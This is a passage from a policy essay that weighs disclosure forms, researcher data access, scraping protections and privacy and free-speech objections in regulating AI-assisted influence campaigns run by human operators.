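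The form would cost companies little money, but they could no longer choose which cases to publicise. They would also have to agree on what counts as one campaign. Google's very short bulletins would change most. Auditors would get much of what they want, and people who already trust disclosure would have little reason to object to more of it. Sceptics would have the figures to check their belief that most campaigns fail.

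Shared account lists, like those in Twitter's former archive, would let outsiders match one company's cases with another's.

Publishing a full list of accounts risks wrongly accusing real people whose accounts can end up in these networks, as the weather forecaster Adam Klotz's hijacked page did. It would be safer for companies to publish the campaign's websites, phone numbers and page names, and give vetted researchers the full list of accounts, with a way for owners to challenge their inclusion. Publishing a code calculated from each account's name would let two teams compare accounts without exchanging names, but anyone could run the same calculation on a list of public usernames and recover most of the names.

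Researchers who build detection software would benefit most from access to platform data. Supporters of making that access a legal requirement would cite Twitter's archive, which its new owner had no obligation to continue.

### Access to records and the right to collect data

Giving vetted outsiders access to developers' misuse records is the proposal most directly relevant to AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine see the DSA as a chance for outsiders to examine how ChatGPT works. To cover other developers, lawmakers would have to extend the DSA to AI companies with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, or add a separate access right to the AI Act.

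Researchers could answer most questions without reading anyone's conversations. A table of banned accounts could show when each account opened, when the company banned it, what first raised suspicion, which languages the user wrote in and whether the user appealed. To estimate how often bans are wrong, independent reviewers would have to read a random sample of cases. If they found mistakes in 10 out of 200, the estimated error rate would be 5 percent, give or take three points. This would be the first independent check on the judgements behind takedown reports.

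This would cost more than a common form because each company would need staff to prepare the data and a secure place for researchers to work. ChatGPT has no followers or reposts, as Lorente and Gardhouse note, so researchers could learn little about reach from its records. To measure reach, they would have to apply separately for a platform's data.

An easier alternative would be to extend the code of practice. Developers that signed it already have to keep records of serious incidents, including the inputs that led to harm, for at least five years. If the next version required them to report influence campaigns, the AI Office could publish yearly totals covering several developers. However, signing is voluntary, and only officials would see the individual reports. Supporters of legally required access would welcome this as a first step, but auditors would want more than totals.

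Legal protection for researchers who collect data themselves does not depend on the companies' cooperation. Boutopoulou's taskforce wants this protection for scraping, as do Keller and Levy. The Commission's decision against X already gives eligible researchers some protection in the EU.

A good law would go further and cover journalists as well as researchers. It would also protect people who agree to record the ads on their own screens, since the best way to test an ad library is to compare it with the ads users saw. In return, anyone who collected the data would have to store it securely and delete what they did not need.

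Such a law would cost the public little, but platforms would struggle to tell a researcher's software from that of a company harvesting data to sell, and they could still block both. The law would appeal to the widest range of people, from auditors to sceptics who distrust government access, because researchers would not need permission from a platform or a regulator. But it would cover only what people can see, so it would not reveal prompts, logins or payments.

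### The objections

Privacy is a stronger objection to opening AI developers' records than to opening ad libraries. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that a person may reveal a job, an illness, a location and political leanings in a single chatbot session. Some accounts in a file on suspected campaigns will belong to innocent people. These risks are a good reason to give researchers counts and coded tables by default, and to let them read only a small sample of conversations under a regulator's supervision. Totals identify nobody, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them.

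Operators could learn from disclosures, and some try to, as the Social Design Agency did. But a list of removed accounts gives away little, because an operator already knows which of its accounts have disappeared. The signal that led investigators to those accounts is far more useful to it. A common form could therefore record the type of lead, such as a tip from another company, and leave out the technical detail. Companies could also delay publication while an investigation continued, as long as they still counted the case in that year's total.

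A harder problem is that governments could turn the data against political speech. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues cite a European media freedom official's warning that a blanket ban on propaganda would breach international standards on free expression because "propaganda" is such a broad term. The word "foreign" is also a problem. They point out that green parties in different countries can run coordinated campaigns without many people calling it foreign propaganda, and that people sometimes wrongly saw the Communist International as just a Russian front. If an international environmental group used its own name to help real residents oppose the gas terminal, the records might show foreign money, shared wording and AI-written leaflets, even though none of that would be deceptive.

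A disclosure rule should depend on whether people hid who they were, not on their opinions. Who receives the data matters too. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. A rule on influence campaigns built the same way would let politicians read about their critics while the public saw only a summary. To prevent this, a rule could publish the totals to everyone and require a court order before officials could see individual case files. In the US, such a rule might still fail in court, as Maryland's law on political ad records did. Sridhar notes that a 2025 ruling struck down part of California's law on deepfakes in elections.

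None of the rules for AI developers would cover models that operators run on their own computers. If 60 of 100 campaigns that use AI relied only on such models, even perfect reports from every AI company would describe at most 40. Stricter reporting duties might also push more operators towards local models, so the reported total could fall while the number of campaigns rose. Anyone who reads a falling total as good news should therefore compare it with what platforms find.

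The rules for platforms would hold up better, because a campaign needs an audience however it produces its text. If the firm behind Harbour Families wrote everything on a local model, it would still need to buy ads, open accounts or put up a website. Payer verification, shared account lists and an ad library that kept removed ads would still work.

They would not have caught the Iranian operators, whose articles appeared in real news outlets that OpenAI did not name. If the common form had a field for each byline and publication, editors would have known which articles to check, and readers could have found out whether they had read any of them.
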